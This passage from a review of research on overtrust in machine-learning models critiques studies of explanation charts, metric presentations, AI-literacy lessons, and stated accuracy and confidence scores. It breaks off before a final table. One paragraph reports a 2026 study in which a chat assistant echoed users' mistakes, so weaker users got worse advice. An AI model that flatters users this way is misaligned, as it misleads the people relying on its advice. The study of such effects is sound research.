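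The missing ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant noticed it, couldn't explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it so clearly. Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with the chart, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test used the same faulty data as the model, so its agreement with the chart was not evidence that the model was reliable.

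On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two were skeptical and made little use of them, and one of these two noticed that the charts had incompatible scales.

With 11 people, the result for the missing ages is imprecise, since a standard 95% interval around 4 in 11 runs from about 15% to 65%. The interval for the duplicate categories runs from about 2% to 38%, so most data scientists like these would probably miss them. A bigger problem is that nobody looked for the faults without the tools, so the study can't show whether the charts made people less critical or merely failed to help.

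Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same models and charts. They asked participants what the axes meant. One axis of each chart showed a score for how much a variable contributes to the prediction, and few participants could explain that score.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one person's prediction | Chart of one variable's effect | Chart of overall importance |
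|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many in the last group mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income category. Someone who makes that mistake could read a contribution of 0.6 from education as a 60% chance of a high income.

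In an experiment within the survey, the researchers randomly gave about half the participants charts with the variable names rearranged, so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% leaned against.

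Ratings stayed just as high when the explanations were nonsensical, which is stronger evidence of overtrust than a high rating alone. Many participants relied on intuition, and some invented reasons for whatever the chart showed. One participant who was shown manipulated charts explained why a married, college-educated man in a full-time private job would naturally earn a lot. Another was ready to deploy the model because its performance numbers seemed good. Some of the sceptics wanted more statistical evidence, and one refused to deploy the model without a confidence interval or an overall test score.

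People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They also tended to be less confident, but only weakly so. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the models, which corresponds to about 3% and 7% of the variation. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses. Individual cases varied. A participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the age chart, while one with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the manipulated charts.

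Later researchers have tried adding text to make such charts easier to understand. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without a description written by a language model. The text raised self-reported understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, but Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts better. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who read the charts more accurately tended to be more confident that they understood them, but the correlation was only 0.49, so people could still be confident and wrong.

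### Why error figures did not inform domain experts

Domain experts often learn about a model from a data scientist's presentation. For *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists and six domain experts at a large pharmaceutical company about such presentations. The domain experts worked in drug safety, quality assurance, finance and the commercial side of the business. All participants answered the same questions about regression models, which predict a quantity.

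The median data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times and the median expert 3.5 times. The experts couldn't interpret the figures. One wanted to know where a score came from and what the highest and lowest possible scores were. Another normally worked with p-values and found it hard to remember when a high number was good. This differs between the standard regression metrics, since a good model has a high R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for) and a low mean absolute error (the average size of the mistakes).

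Like accuracy, these figures need a baseline. A mean absolute error of two days in predicting hospital stays is unimpressive if guessing the average stay for every patient gives an error of 2.2 days.

Suh and colleagues found that residual plots could confuse experts further, and that data scientists then fell back on metrics. A residual plot shows the error of each prediction, often against the predicted value. A data scientist knows that an even scatter around zero is a good sign and that a funnel shape means the errors grow with the prediction, but someone who has never learned this sees only dots. One expert said data scientists were so used to their charts that they didn't always realize others couldn't read them.

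Presenters may not hear about the confusion. One expert thought much of the audience would be too embarrassed to admit they didn't understand. A data scientist kept definitions on back-up slides and showed them only if someone asked. The two groups also used the same words differently. Data scientists used "value" for a number, while experts used it for the model's worth to the business.

The experts still cared about statistical performance. All of them wanted to know when a model would fail. One, discussing a model that predicts water quality, pointed out that people would drink the water. Experts also wanted comparisons with their current methods, and all of them wanted to try their own inputs. One data scientist complained that experts watching a demonstration asked about colours and labels and overlooked key assumptions, but that is one person's account of other people's behaviour.

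From the interviews, Suh and colleagues derived nine guidelines for presenting a model:

1. Annotate charts so that each has a clear message.
2. Compare the model with current practice, a simple baseline and, if possible, a perfect model.
3. Show visually what a summary metric means and how individual cases relate to it.
4. Point out outliers and offer plausible explanations for them.
5. Describe the training and test data and any processing, with examples.
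6. State the model's limitations and blind spots, especially if it would replace an existing method.
7. Start slowly and offer to speed up.
8. Provide definitions in an appendix or in a document to read beforehand.
9. Use realistic examples tied to the audience's goals.

The second, fourth and sixth protect most directly against overtrust, because they show the audience how much better the model is and where it fails. Annotation could reduce overtrust or increase it. Suh and colleagues note that it gives the presenter more control over the message, and a presenter can use that control to clarify a weak result or to oversell it.

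About six months later, four of the six experts returned for a demonstration. They heard two presentations, each proposing to replace an existing model with a new one. The first was about cars' fuel consumption and gave a table of metrics without charts. The second was about California house prices and followed the guidelines. It added definitions, a description of the data, examples where the new model did worse than the old one, and four kinds of chart. The experts rated from 1 to 7 how helpful each chart was.

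| Chart | What it showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Several measures of error for different subgroups of the data | 7.0 |
| Scatterplot | Predicted against actual values, with an ellipse to convey R² | 6.5 |
| Paired histograms | The distribution of predicted values beside that of actual values | 6.0 |
| Sorted bars | The size of each error, largest first, with a line for the average | 2.75 |

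The experts said they got insights quickly from charts but had to study text and numbers. They rated the examples of the new model's failures 6.75, higher than any other addition except the heatmap. One said the explanations of poor results would help him decide whether a model could be improved or was a "no-go".

These ratings measure how helpful the charts seemed, and a chart can seem more helpful than it is. The experts found the paired histograms easiest to grasp, but two histograms can match perfectly even when every prediction is wrong. Suppose three houses are worth $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, and a model predicts $400,000, $200,000 and $300,000. The distributions are identical, but the average error is about $133,000. The histograms can reveal some faults in a model, such as a failure to predict any very high prices, but they can't show that its predictions for particular houses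 are accurate.

The experts disliked the sorted bars because the two models looked alike and they couldn't tell what to conclude. Suh and colleagues recommend leaving out charts that have no obvious story, which seems risky as a general rule. One expert remarked that the two models' errors really were close, in which case the bars showed something true and relevant. If presenters remove every chart on which the models look similar, the audience will see only charts that make the new model look different.

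The new model was better in both presentations, so the demonstration couldn't show whether the guidelines would help experts reject a bad one. The experts also always saw the improved presentation second, with all the additions at once. The company has begun to adopt the guidelines and reports that experts ask more questions, but Suh and colleagues could not test whether the guidelines affect which models get deployed.

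### Judging a model by whether its output looks right

Without an accuracy figure, people must judge a model from its output. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed ten students who had taken a course in machine learning or data science and five engineers who built such systems. Before the interviews, participants reviewed the predictions of three image classifiers, which were 51%, 65% and 83% accurate on unseen images. Each classifier sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as cat, dog and airplane. The display showed the top prediction, the top three, or the top three with bars for their probabilities, and participants saw ten predictions for each combination of classifier and display.

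All 15 participants found the probability bars the most helpful, and ten found the single prediction the least helpful. Participants also counted errors and considered how bad each one was. Five were more lenient about mistakes that a person might make, and considered calling a cat a dog less serious than calling it an airplane.

Counting errors is sensible, but ten images are too few to judge accuracy reliably. A classifier that is right 65% of the time will get at least eight of ten images right in about 26% of such samples, and one that is right 83% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about 23%. One participant worried that he had seen only a snapshot. An engineer said the first error destroyed his trust, although even the best of the three classifiers would make at least one mistake in ten images about 84% of the time.

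The plausibility of an error can be a good guide to how much harm it will do. In a photo collection, a dog among the cats is less of a nuisance than an airplane. But plausibility is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. A readmission model that wrongly flags frail 85-year-olds will look more sensible than one that wrongly flags healthy 20-year-olds, even if both make the same number of mistakes. The plausible errors are also harder for a nurse to catch. Heuer and Breiter suggest that designers could use implausible errors to warn people about an untrustworthy system, but this would work only if worse models reliably made more of them, which the interviews can't establish.

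All the participants liked the probability bars, but their preference should also carry limited weight. The paper reports no test of whether the bars improved anyone's estimate of accuracy or whether the probabilities were well calibrated.

#### Four people and a price forecast

Expectations also mattered in *Trust in Prediction Models*, a pilot study by Ooge and Verbert (2021). Four men who worked in agriculture and food, all with experience of predictive modelling, explored a forecast of food prices in European countries. They first saw past prices and a forecast for one country. The researchers then added, one at a time, uncertainty bands around the forecast, the model's fit to past prices, and uncertainty bands around that fit. They then repeated all four steps with two countries. At each step, the participants talked about what they saw and answered four questions about trust adapted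 from Jian and colleagues' scale.

Two participants trusted the model and two did not, despite their similar expertise. The forecast was a simple curve, a third-degree polynomial, which the researchers had fitted to past prices and extended by five years only for illustration. It did not account for weather, politics or consumer behaviour. Both sceptics asked how the model worked. One of the trusting participants assumed that its developers were competent. The other trusted it because prices usually rise, and remained confident after correctly guessing that it was a regression.

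Ooge and Verbert identified six influences on trust, in order of prominence: whether the results matched expectations, whether the participant understood the model, whether it showed uncertainty, who had developed it, where the data came from, and how well it had performed in the past. All four participants welcomed the uncertainty bands. The two trusting participants said the bands increased their trust, one because they suggested that someone had properly considered the statistics. The sceptics regarded reasonable uncertainty as a minimum requirement. For at least one participant, then, the presence of bands was a sign of quality regardless of their width.

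The sceptics' trust rose when they saw how closely the curve followed past prices. But the researchers had fitted the curve to those same prices, so a close match was no evidence of statistical performance. A flexible curve can follow the past almost exactly and still forecast badly. Two people with modelling experience found the match reassuring, which suggests that an interface should label it clearly or show the model's errors on held-out years instead.

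A study of four participants can reveal a way of thinking but can't show how common it is. If 30% of similar experts reason in a certain way, a random group of four has about a 76% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10% do, the chance falls to 34%. The list of six influences is therefore probably incomplete, and their order could easily change with more participants.

Ooge and Verbert also found two problems with relying on what people report. Asking the same trust questions eight times may have pushed participants towards firmer answers, and one said he supposed the researchers wanted "more stronger" ones. Two participants rated their own knowledge at 2 and 2.75 out of 5, but the researchers scored both at 4.5 or higher for their background and use of technical vocabulary. A study that selected experts by self-rating alone would have excluded them.

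### Why numbers look intelligent

The mere presence of numbers sometimes affects how people judge a system. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no background in AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions, with the same successes and failures. The first robot gave reasons for its actions in plain language, the second only announced them, and the third displayed a list of unlabelled numbers.

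The numbers were the model's estimates of the future reward from each possible action. They could in principle show which action the model rated highest, but not why, and the display didn't identify the actions. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, and explained their rankings in writing.

Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with numbers less understandable than the one that announced its actions, yet ranked it as more intelligent. They saw the numbers as evidence of an algorithm, and many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. The online workers showed no clear preference between these two robots on intelligence, but preferred the announcing robot on the other four qualities. Some took the difficulty of the numbers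 as a sign of superior intelligence. One wrote that "because I could not understand" the output, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

All three robots behaved identically, so differences in performance can't explain the rankings. In this respect, the design is much stronger than an interview about a model of unknown quality. But participants could not give ties, so someone who thought the robots equally intelligent still had to rank them. A small minority of the students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, so the display did give them useful information. Ehsan and colleagues call the faith in numbers "unwarranted" based on their reading of the written answers, but they did not count how many people in each group showed it.

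The AI group also consisted of undergraduates, and the task was a game about robots, so the result may not apply to practitioners looking at a chart of predictions. If it does, adding decimals or raw model outputs to a chart could make a model look more capable, both to people who can't interpret the numbers and to some who have been taught how they work.

### What people say they want to see

People often say they want better evidence about a model than they actually use to judge it. For *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11 researchers at an international conservation centre about models that learn general patterns from satellite data, which users then adapt to tasks such as mapping land cover. Ten of the researchers answered a question about what would matter most for trusting a model's output in a scientific publication or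 policy recommendation. Five chose a clear visualization of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, three chose high accuracy on benchmark datasets, one chose agreement with domain knowledge, and one chose explanations of the model's reasoning.

Young and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that experts put uncertainty ahead of benchmarks. Five of the 10 respondents chose uncertainty maps, and if one of them had chosen benchmark accuracy instead, the two would have tied. The 95% interval around that 50% share runs from about 24% to 76%. The respondents also rated the importance of benchmark performance at 6.0 out of 7, so choosing uncertainty first did not mean dismissing accuracy. In the earlier survey by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, only one respondent named uncertainty when asked what they would like to see visualized.

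The conservation researchers described checking models in ways that resemble the behaviour in the smaller studies. Ten of the 11 compared a model's output by eye with high-resolution images, and nine considered whether the patterns made ecological or geographical sense. Nine compared the output with field data, eight compared it with published benchmarks, and seven tested the model on areas they knew to be difficult. Field data can provide a real test of performance, but a map that makes ecological sense may still be wrong, particularly if the model has learned the same general patterns that the expert expects and misses an unusual patch of forest.

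The survey recorded what people said they do, and Young and colleagues did not observe them at work. An ecologist may sincerely value uncertainty maps and still check first whether the model puts the forest in the right place. The respondents also had little chance to learn how useful such maps would be. Young and colleagues reviewed 89 geospatial models and found that outsiders could use 63 of them, none of which came with a documented way to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction.

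## Comparisons of people with more and less knowledge of machine learning

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read explanation charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. This doesn't show that knowledge in general protects people from overtrust, because knowledge can mean reading charts well, understanding how models work, knowing the subject, or judging one's own ability. A nurse may read a scatterplot well and know a lot about heart failure, but know nothing about models and have a poor idea of how good her own forecasts are. The studies below mostly examine these abilities separately.

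### Reading the display

People without a machine-learning background can learn to read a fairly complicated display of a classifier. *MultiCaM-Vis* (Dilawer and Humayoun, 2023) describes a tool for inspecting a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In its main chart, each class has a vertical axis, and each photograph is a line that crosses every axis at the probability the model gave to that class. Another chart arranges classes in a ring and joins those the model confuses, with wider bands for more frequent mistakes. Twelve graduate students, seven with a machine-learning background, followed a tutorial, then used the charts to find correct and incorrect classifications, apply filters and interpret colours.

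In Dilawer and Humayoun's study, the students with a machine-learning background were 94% accurate and the others 85.67%, and the gap was 7 to 9 points on each of the three tasks. The less experienced group had only five people, so one person scoring about 42 points below everyone else could have produced the whole difference. The study also measured only whether participants could find information, and a user who finds every misclassified photograph could still trust the classifier too much.

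### Knowing how the model works

Xia and colleagues separated chart reading from knowledge of the model. They recruited 47 university students from computer science, business, biomedicine and other fields, and analysed 44 after excluding those who answered unusually quickly or slowly. The students interpreted scatterplots of 170 wines, made with two methods that reduce several measurements of each wine to a position in two dimensions.

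Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted mixture of measurements along which the wines vary most, then a second mixture, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A wine's values on these two mixtures are its coordinates, so a reader can use the weights to work out what it means for a wine to lie further to the right. The axes of a t-SNE plot can't be interpreted this way. t-SNE moves points until wines with similar measurements are close together, so near neighbours are usually similar, but the distance between two widely separated points is a poor guide to how much the wines differ.

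For each method, the students answered five questions about how it works and ten that required them to interpret a plot. In one t-SNE question, they had to say whether the distance between two marked wines was above average, average, below average or impossible to determine. The question tested whether students would wrongly treat distance on the screen as distance in the original data.

| | PCA | t-SNE |
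|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the method | 67.7% | 71.4% |
| Correct interpretations of plots | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.653 | 0.450 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.44 to 0.80 | 0.18 to 0.66 |

The same students scored 97.3% on basic scatterplot reading, so their trouble with the PCA and t-SNE plots had little to do with reading positions on a chart. Knowledge of the method accounted for about 43% of the variation in interpretation scores for PCA and 20% for t-SNE. Knowing more did not make students faster, and those who knew more about PCA tended to spend longer on its plots.

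Some of the correlation may reflect general ability or effort, since a careful student would do well on both sets of questions. The questions about each method also came before its plots and may have reminded students what to look for. Xia and colleagues had told some students in advance which topics to expect, but adjusting for this barely changed the correlations.

This experiment bears only indirectly on trust in predictions, because neither method made predictions and the students saw no error rates or confidence scores. The results do suggest how misreading a plot could lead to overtrust. If a hospital tool arranged patients with t-SNE, a user might see a tight cluster of red dots far from the blue ones and conclude that the model could easily tell the two groups apart. Testing whether users make this mistake, and whether knowing about t-SNE prevents it, would require an experiment with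 real predictions.

#### Following wrong recommendations

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) compared people's knowledge with their use of predictions. They gave 175 adults 11 questions on maths and logic and 11 on machine learning, followed by 32 questions from two perceptual tasks. In one task, participants told similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars. In the other, they decided which of two photographs showed more people. The recommendations came from real image models that were right between 72% and 93% of the time, depending on the type of image, but the researchers chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong.

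Participants answered some questions alone and others with a recommendation from the model. Sometimes the recommendation came with four short videos, either optional or compulsory, about the model's training data, its design, its accuracy on that type of image and its output for that question. Half of the wrong recommendations came with a sign that they might be wrong, which was either very low and nearly equal probabilities for both answers (in questions about animals) or a photograph that was dark, blurry or otherwise flawed (in questions about crowds).

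| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without a recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct recommendations followed | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong recommendations followed, no warning sign | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| Wrong recommendations followed, warning sign | 71.6% | 59.4% |

Participants could distinguish good recommendations from bad ones to some extent. They did this better for crowds, where they also did better without recommendations. Suresh and colleagues then divided participants into five groups by test score. The groups did about equally well without recommendations, so differences in their ability to recognise a jaguar are unlikely to explain differences in how they used the recommendations.

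All five groups followed wrong recommendations. The 19 people with high scores in both maths and machine learning resisted them best, significantly better than every group except the one with high maths scores and medium machine-learning scores. But among people with similar maths knowledge, those with medium machine-learning knowledge did no better than those with little. Strong maths knowledge did help people with medium machine-learning knowledge when the videos were compulsory, so resistance to wrong recommendations may come partly from being comfortable with numbers. No group combined weak maths with strong machine learning, so the study can't separate the effects of maths and machine-learning knowledge in the group that did best.

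The videos did not make anyone more accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Participants followed recommendations 2 to 8 percentage points more often with videos, although only the largest increase, for compulsory videos about crowds, was statistically significant. The accuracy stated in a video did not correlate with how often people followed the model. In the groups with the most knowledge, people who watched the video about the model's output were more likely to reject a recommendation with a warning sign, whereas people with weak maths who watched it were less likely to. Only two of the ten group comparisons behind this pattern were significant, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

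Suresh and colleagues conclude that people trust recommendations when they shouldn't. But they made half the advice wrong, as Bo and colleagues did, and this design penalises people for following a model that is usually right. People who saw the recommendations were right about 56% of the time on animals and 63% on crowds, worse than they did unaided. If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had followed good and bad advice at the same rates as in the study, they would have scored about 77% and 79%, well above their unaided results.

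Participants' responses to warning signs are better evidence of overtrust. Someone who sees that the model gives nearly equal, very low probabilities to "leopard" and "jaguar" has little reason to prefer its answer. Participants still followed 71.6% of such recommendations, although that figure includes people who never saw the probabilities.

### Knowing the subject

Subject knowledge seems to protect people only a little from wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors' and online workers' decisions about tutoring, some made with AI suggestions. When a wrong suggestion appeared without an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. Tutors also did better when the tool highlighted parts of the material, but not significantly better when it gave only written reasoning.

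These rates include mistakes that participants would have made anyway, so even the control group, which saw no suggestions, has an "over-reliance" rate, though it is significantly lower. Tutors and online workers did not differ significantly in the control condition, which suggests that the tutors' advantage came more from resisting bad advice than from knowing the answers. However, the groups may still have differed in skill by an amount too small to detect.

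Rejecting bad advice helps experts only if they still follow good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* cites work by Logg and colleagues in which experts tended to discount an algorithm's advice more than lay people did. It also describes an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues that used a game in which diners split a restaurant bill. Players who considered themselves very familiar with the game reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. A researcher relying only on a questionnaire would have judged these players the most likely to overtrust the assistant.

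### Judging one's own ability

To decide whether to follow a model, people also need some idea of how good their own answer is. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju examined whether this effect influences reliance on AI advice. They gave 249 online participants logic questions, showed them AI advice after each first answer, and let them answer again. The advice was right for four of the six questions in each set. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of the six they had got right, and the researchers grouped them by the error in that estimate.

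| First six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated themselves relied on the advice less, and the researchers concluded that this under-reliance, the opposite of overtrust, lowered their scores. The groups differed greatly in how often they switched their answers, but part of that difference comes from how the groups were defined. Most of the advice was right, so people who rejected it tended to score lower, and a lower score makes any given self-estimate more likely to be an overestimate. The results therefore can't show that overestimating themselves caused people to reject the advice.

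The researchers also randomly gave about half the participants a tutorial between the two sets of questions, with four practice questions, the correct answers and explanations of any mistakes. Among those who took it, people who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51% correct, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the second group overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them its mistakes.

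Chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose everyone had a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, close to the participants' actual average, and everyone guessed that they had got four out of six. About half would score three or lower and count as overestimating themselves, with an average score of 41%. About a fifth would score five or six and count as underestimating themselves, with an average of 86%. On the next six questions, both groups would average 57%, because luck had determined which group they were in. This is regression to the mean. A comparison between people who did and did not take the tutorial avoids this problem, and it showed that the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance by the researchers' threshold.

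*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes a continuing debate over whether the Dunning-Kruger effect has a psychological cause or is merely a statistical effect similar to regression to the mean.

People who know more about AI may even judge their own performance less accurately. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 law-school logic problems with ChatGPT. Participants scored three points higher than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. Results were similar in a second study of 452 people, which included a comparison group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment.

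Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire on which people rate their own abilities. Someone who tends to rate themselves highly could score well on it and also overestimate their logic score, without knowing more about AI than others. Participants were also judging answers they had produced with ChatGPT's help, so an overestimate could reflect too much faith in ChatGPT as well as in themselves.

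### Why group differences do not show that knowledge helps

Self-ratings are a weak way to sort people by knowledge. Suresh and colleagues asked participants to rate their own machine-learning expertise before testing it. The self-ratings of low scorers were spread almost evenly across all five levels, and more low scorers than medium or high scorers called themselves experts. If the researchers had relied on these ratings, their "expert" group would have included many people who knew little about machine learning.

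Even when a study tests participants' knowledge of machine learning, it may not show whether that knowledge improves their judgement, because people who have studied the subject differ from others in many ways. They have usually studied more maths, and they may be more patient with puzzles or more used to doubting a computer's output. Any of these differences could improve their judgement even if their knowledge of models did not. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure, as Suresh and colleagues partly did with maths.

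In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than those who described themselves as "extremely familiar" (cited in Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). The two groups might also differ in age, speciality or confidence in prescribing, which could explain some or all of the difference.

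Chatbots also complicate comparisons of experts and novices because their advice depends on what the user types. In a task that asked people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that people whose first rankings were better also got better advice from the assistant. Advice was worse when the assistant repeated more of the user's mistakes. Experts may therefore get better results than novices because they receive better advice, even if they don't judge it more carefully.

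### Teaching people about machine learning

Random assignment removes most of these problems. If researchers choose at random which half of the participants to teach about machine learning, the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. Chiang and Yin tried this with lay people in a 2021 experiment. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, a brief lesson warning that a model may perform worse on data unlike its training data reduced over-reliance on the model for such data. This result is promising for edge cases, because the lesson covered a specific weakness that participants then encountered.

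Chiang and Yin (2022) tested tutorials in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. The tutorials reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but did not change the reliance of people who were poor at it. This makes sense because doubting a model's answer does little good without a better answer to replace it. The result also means that a tutorial's average effect will depend on how skilled the participants are.

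Later experiments, often with chatbots, have tested similar lessons with less encouraging results. They are not strict replications because they changed the task, the participants and the teaching. Puppart and Aru randomly gave Estonian students in their final year of school either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles using ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The analysis covers 36 students.

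| Average share of recommendations | Short introduction | Longer text | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% | −7 points (−27 to +13) |
| Right ones rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% | +18 points (+2 to +33) |

Puppart and Aru conclude that the longer text did not reduce over-reliance, but the interval is wide enough to include a large reduction. They have better evidence that it made students reject more good advice. Even this is uncertain, because they excluded five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds, and removing careless readers from only one group makes the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The text took about four minutes to read, so even if it failed, that would be little evidence about the effect of a university course. Puppart and Aru note that a five-minute text in a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel did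 reduce over-reliance.

Telling people to be sceptical of AI doesn't seem to help. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports on two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which the AI's advice got worse as the task went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve participants' performance and tended to make it worse. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, an AI-literacy lesson also did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's final rankings.

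A longer lesson with practice had better results in a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught them how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and had them practise checking answers and improving their questions. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type in, and half of these left out important information.

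Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete suggestions, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20, only slightly higher than the other group's 10.3.

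Practice may explain why this workshop was more effective than a short text, but the study can't establish that. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The analysis also leaves out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils about their trust in AI and their awareness of their own thinking. The questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with the final scores (0.01 and 0.04) and did not reliably predict how pupils used the chatbot. This is a reason to be cautious about lessons evaluated by questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, people who played the role of a language model in training scored 55.22 on an AI-literacy scale, and a control group scored 51.44. The higher score included gains on items about understanding AI and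 working with data, but the groups did not differ significantly on items about recognising and resisting persuasion by AI, the skill the study was about.

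## Experiments on accuracy figures and confidence scores

The claim that users overlook statistical performance covers four different failures. Suppose the hospital planner sees "92% accurate" above the chart of readmission predictions. She may:

- fail to notice the figure;
- misunderstand it, for example by reading it as the chance that a red dot is right;
- understand it but lack a baseline, so that she doesn't know that predicting no readmissions at all would score 90%;
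- know all this but give the figure too little weight beside a vivid example, such as a patient who came back by ambulance after the model had predicted he wouldn't.

Larger type might help someone who missed an accuracy figure, but it would not help someone who misread it. Researchers can test whether people notice the figure by showing different figures to different people and checking whether their behaviour differs.

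### Stated accuracy and accuracy in use

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three experiments with online workers. Participants read about real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each answer, they saw the model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. Halfway through the 40 encounters, they saw their own accuracy and the model's, but not which answers were wrong.

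In the first experiment, the researchers told each group either nothing about the model's accuracy or that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large dataset. They repeated the figure beside every prediction. All participants saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from the stated figure.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy in the first half | Did stated accuracy still affect switching in the second half? |
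|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Only when the model had been 100% accurate |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes |

In the first experiment, participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who were told 60% or 70% or given no accuracy figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch rates before the feedback screen and 1.4% after it. Self-reported trust followed the same pattern, with stated accuracy accounting for 5% of the variation before feedback and 0.8% after. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no significant difference.

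The third experiment tested the effect of observed accuracy. All groups saw the same predictions in the second half, but people followed them more often if the model had done better in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy.

Participants may even have given those 20 encounters too much weight. If a model gets 16 of 20 predictions right, a standard 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. Yin and colleagues had measured the stated accuracies on 500 people, and for a score of 90% on a sample that size the interval is only about 87% to 92%. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right in 20 about 13% of the time, so seeing 80% is a weak reason to doubt the larger test. But the same model would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 samples, so people who saw 55% and then disregarded the stated figure were being sensible, at least if they took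 the 20 encounters for a fair sample.

Participants in the first experiment also seemed to under-rely on the model. Only 3.4% of them were as accurate as the model in the first half, yet every group, on average, switched to the model's prediction in fewer than 60% of disagreements. Reliance rose after the feedback screen, even among people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and then saw that it had scored 80%. Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's score with their own, which was usually lower. That fits most of the data, but everyone saw both scores on the same screen, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the model's score.

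### Accuracy figures beside confidence scores

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also used the speed-dating task, showing 1,224 online workers a stated accuracy for the model and a confidence score for each prediction. They randomly varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the model's actual accuracy in the first half of the task (55% or 95%) and the range of the confidence scores (0.5 to 0.8, or 0.8 to 1). In the second half, all eight groups saw the same yes-or-no predictions.

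The table shows how much the higher level of each indicator raised four measures in the second half. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

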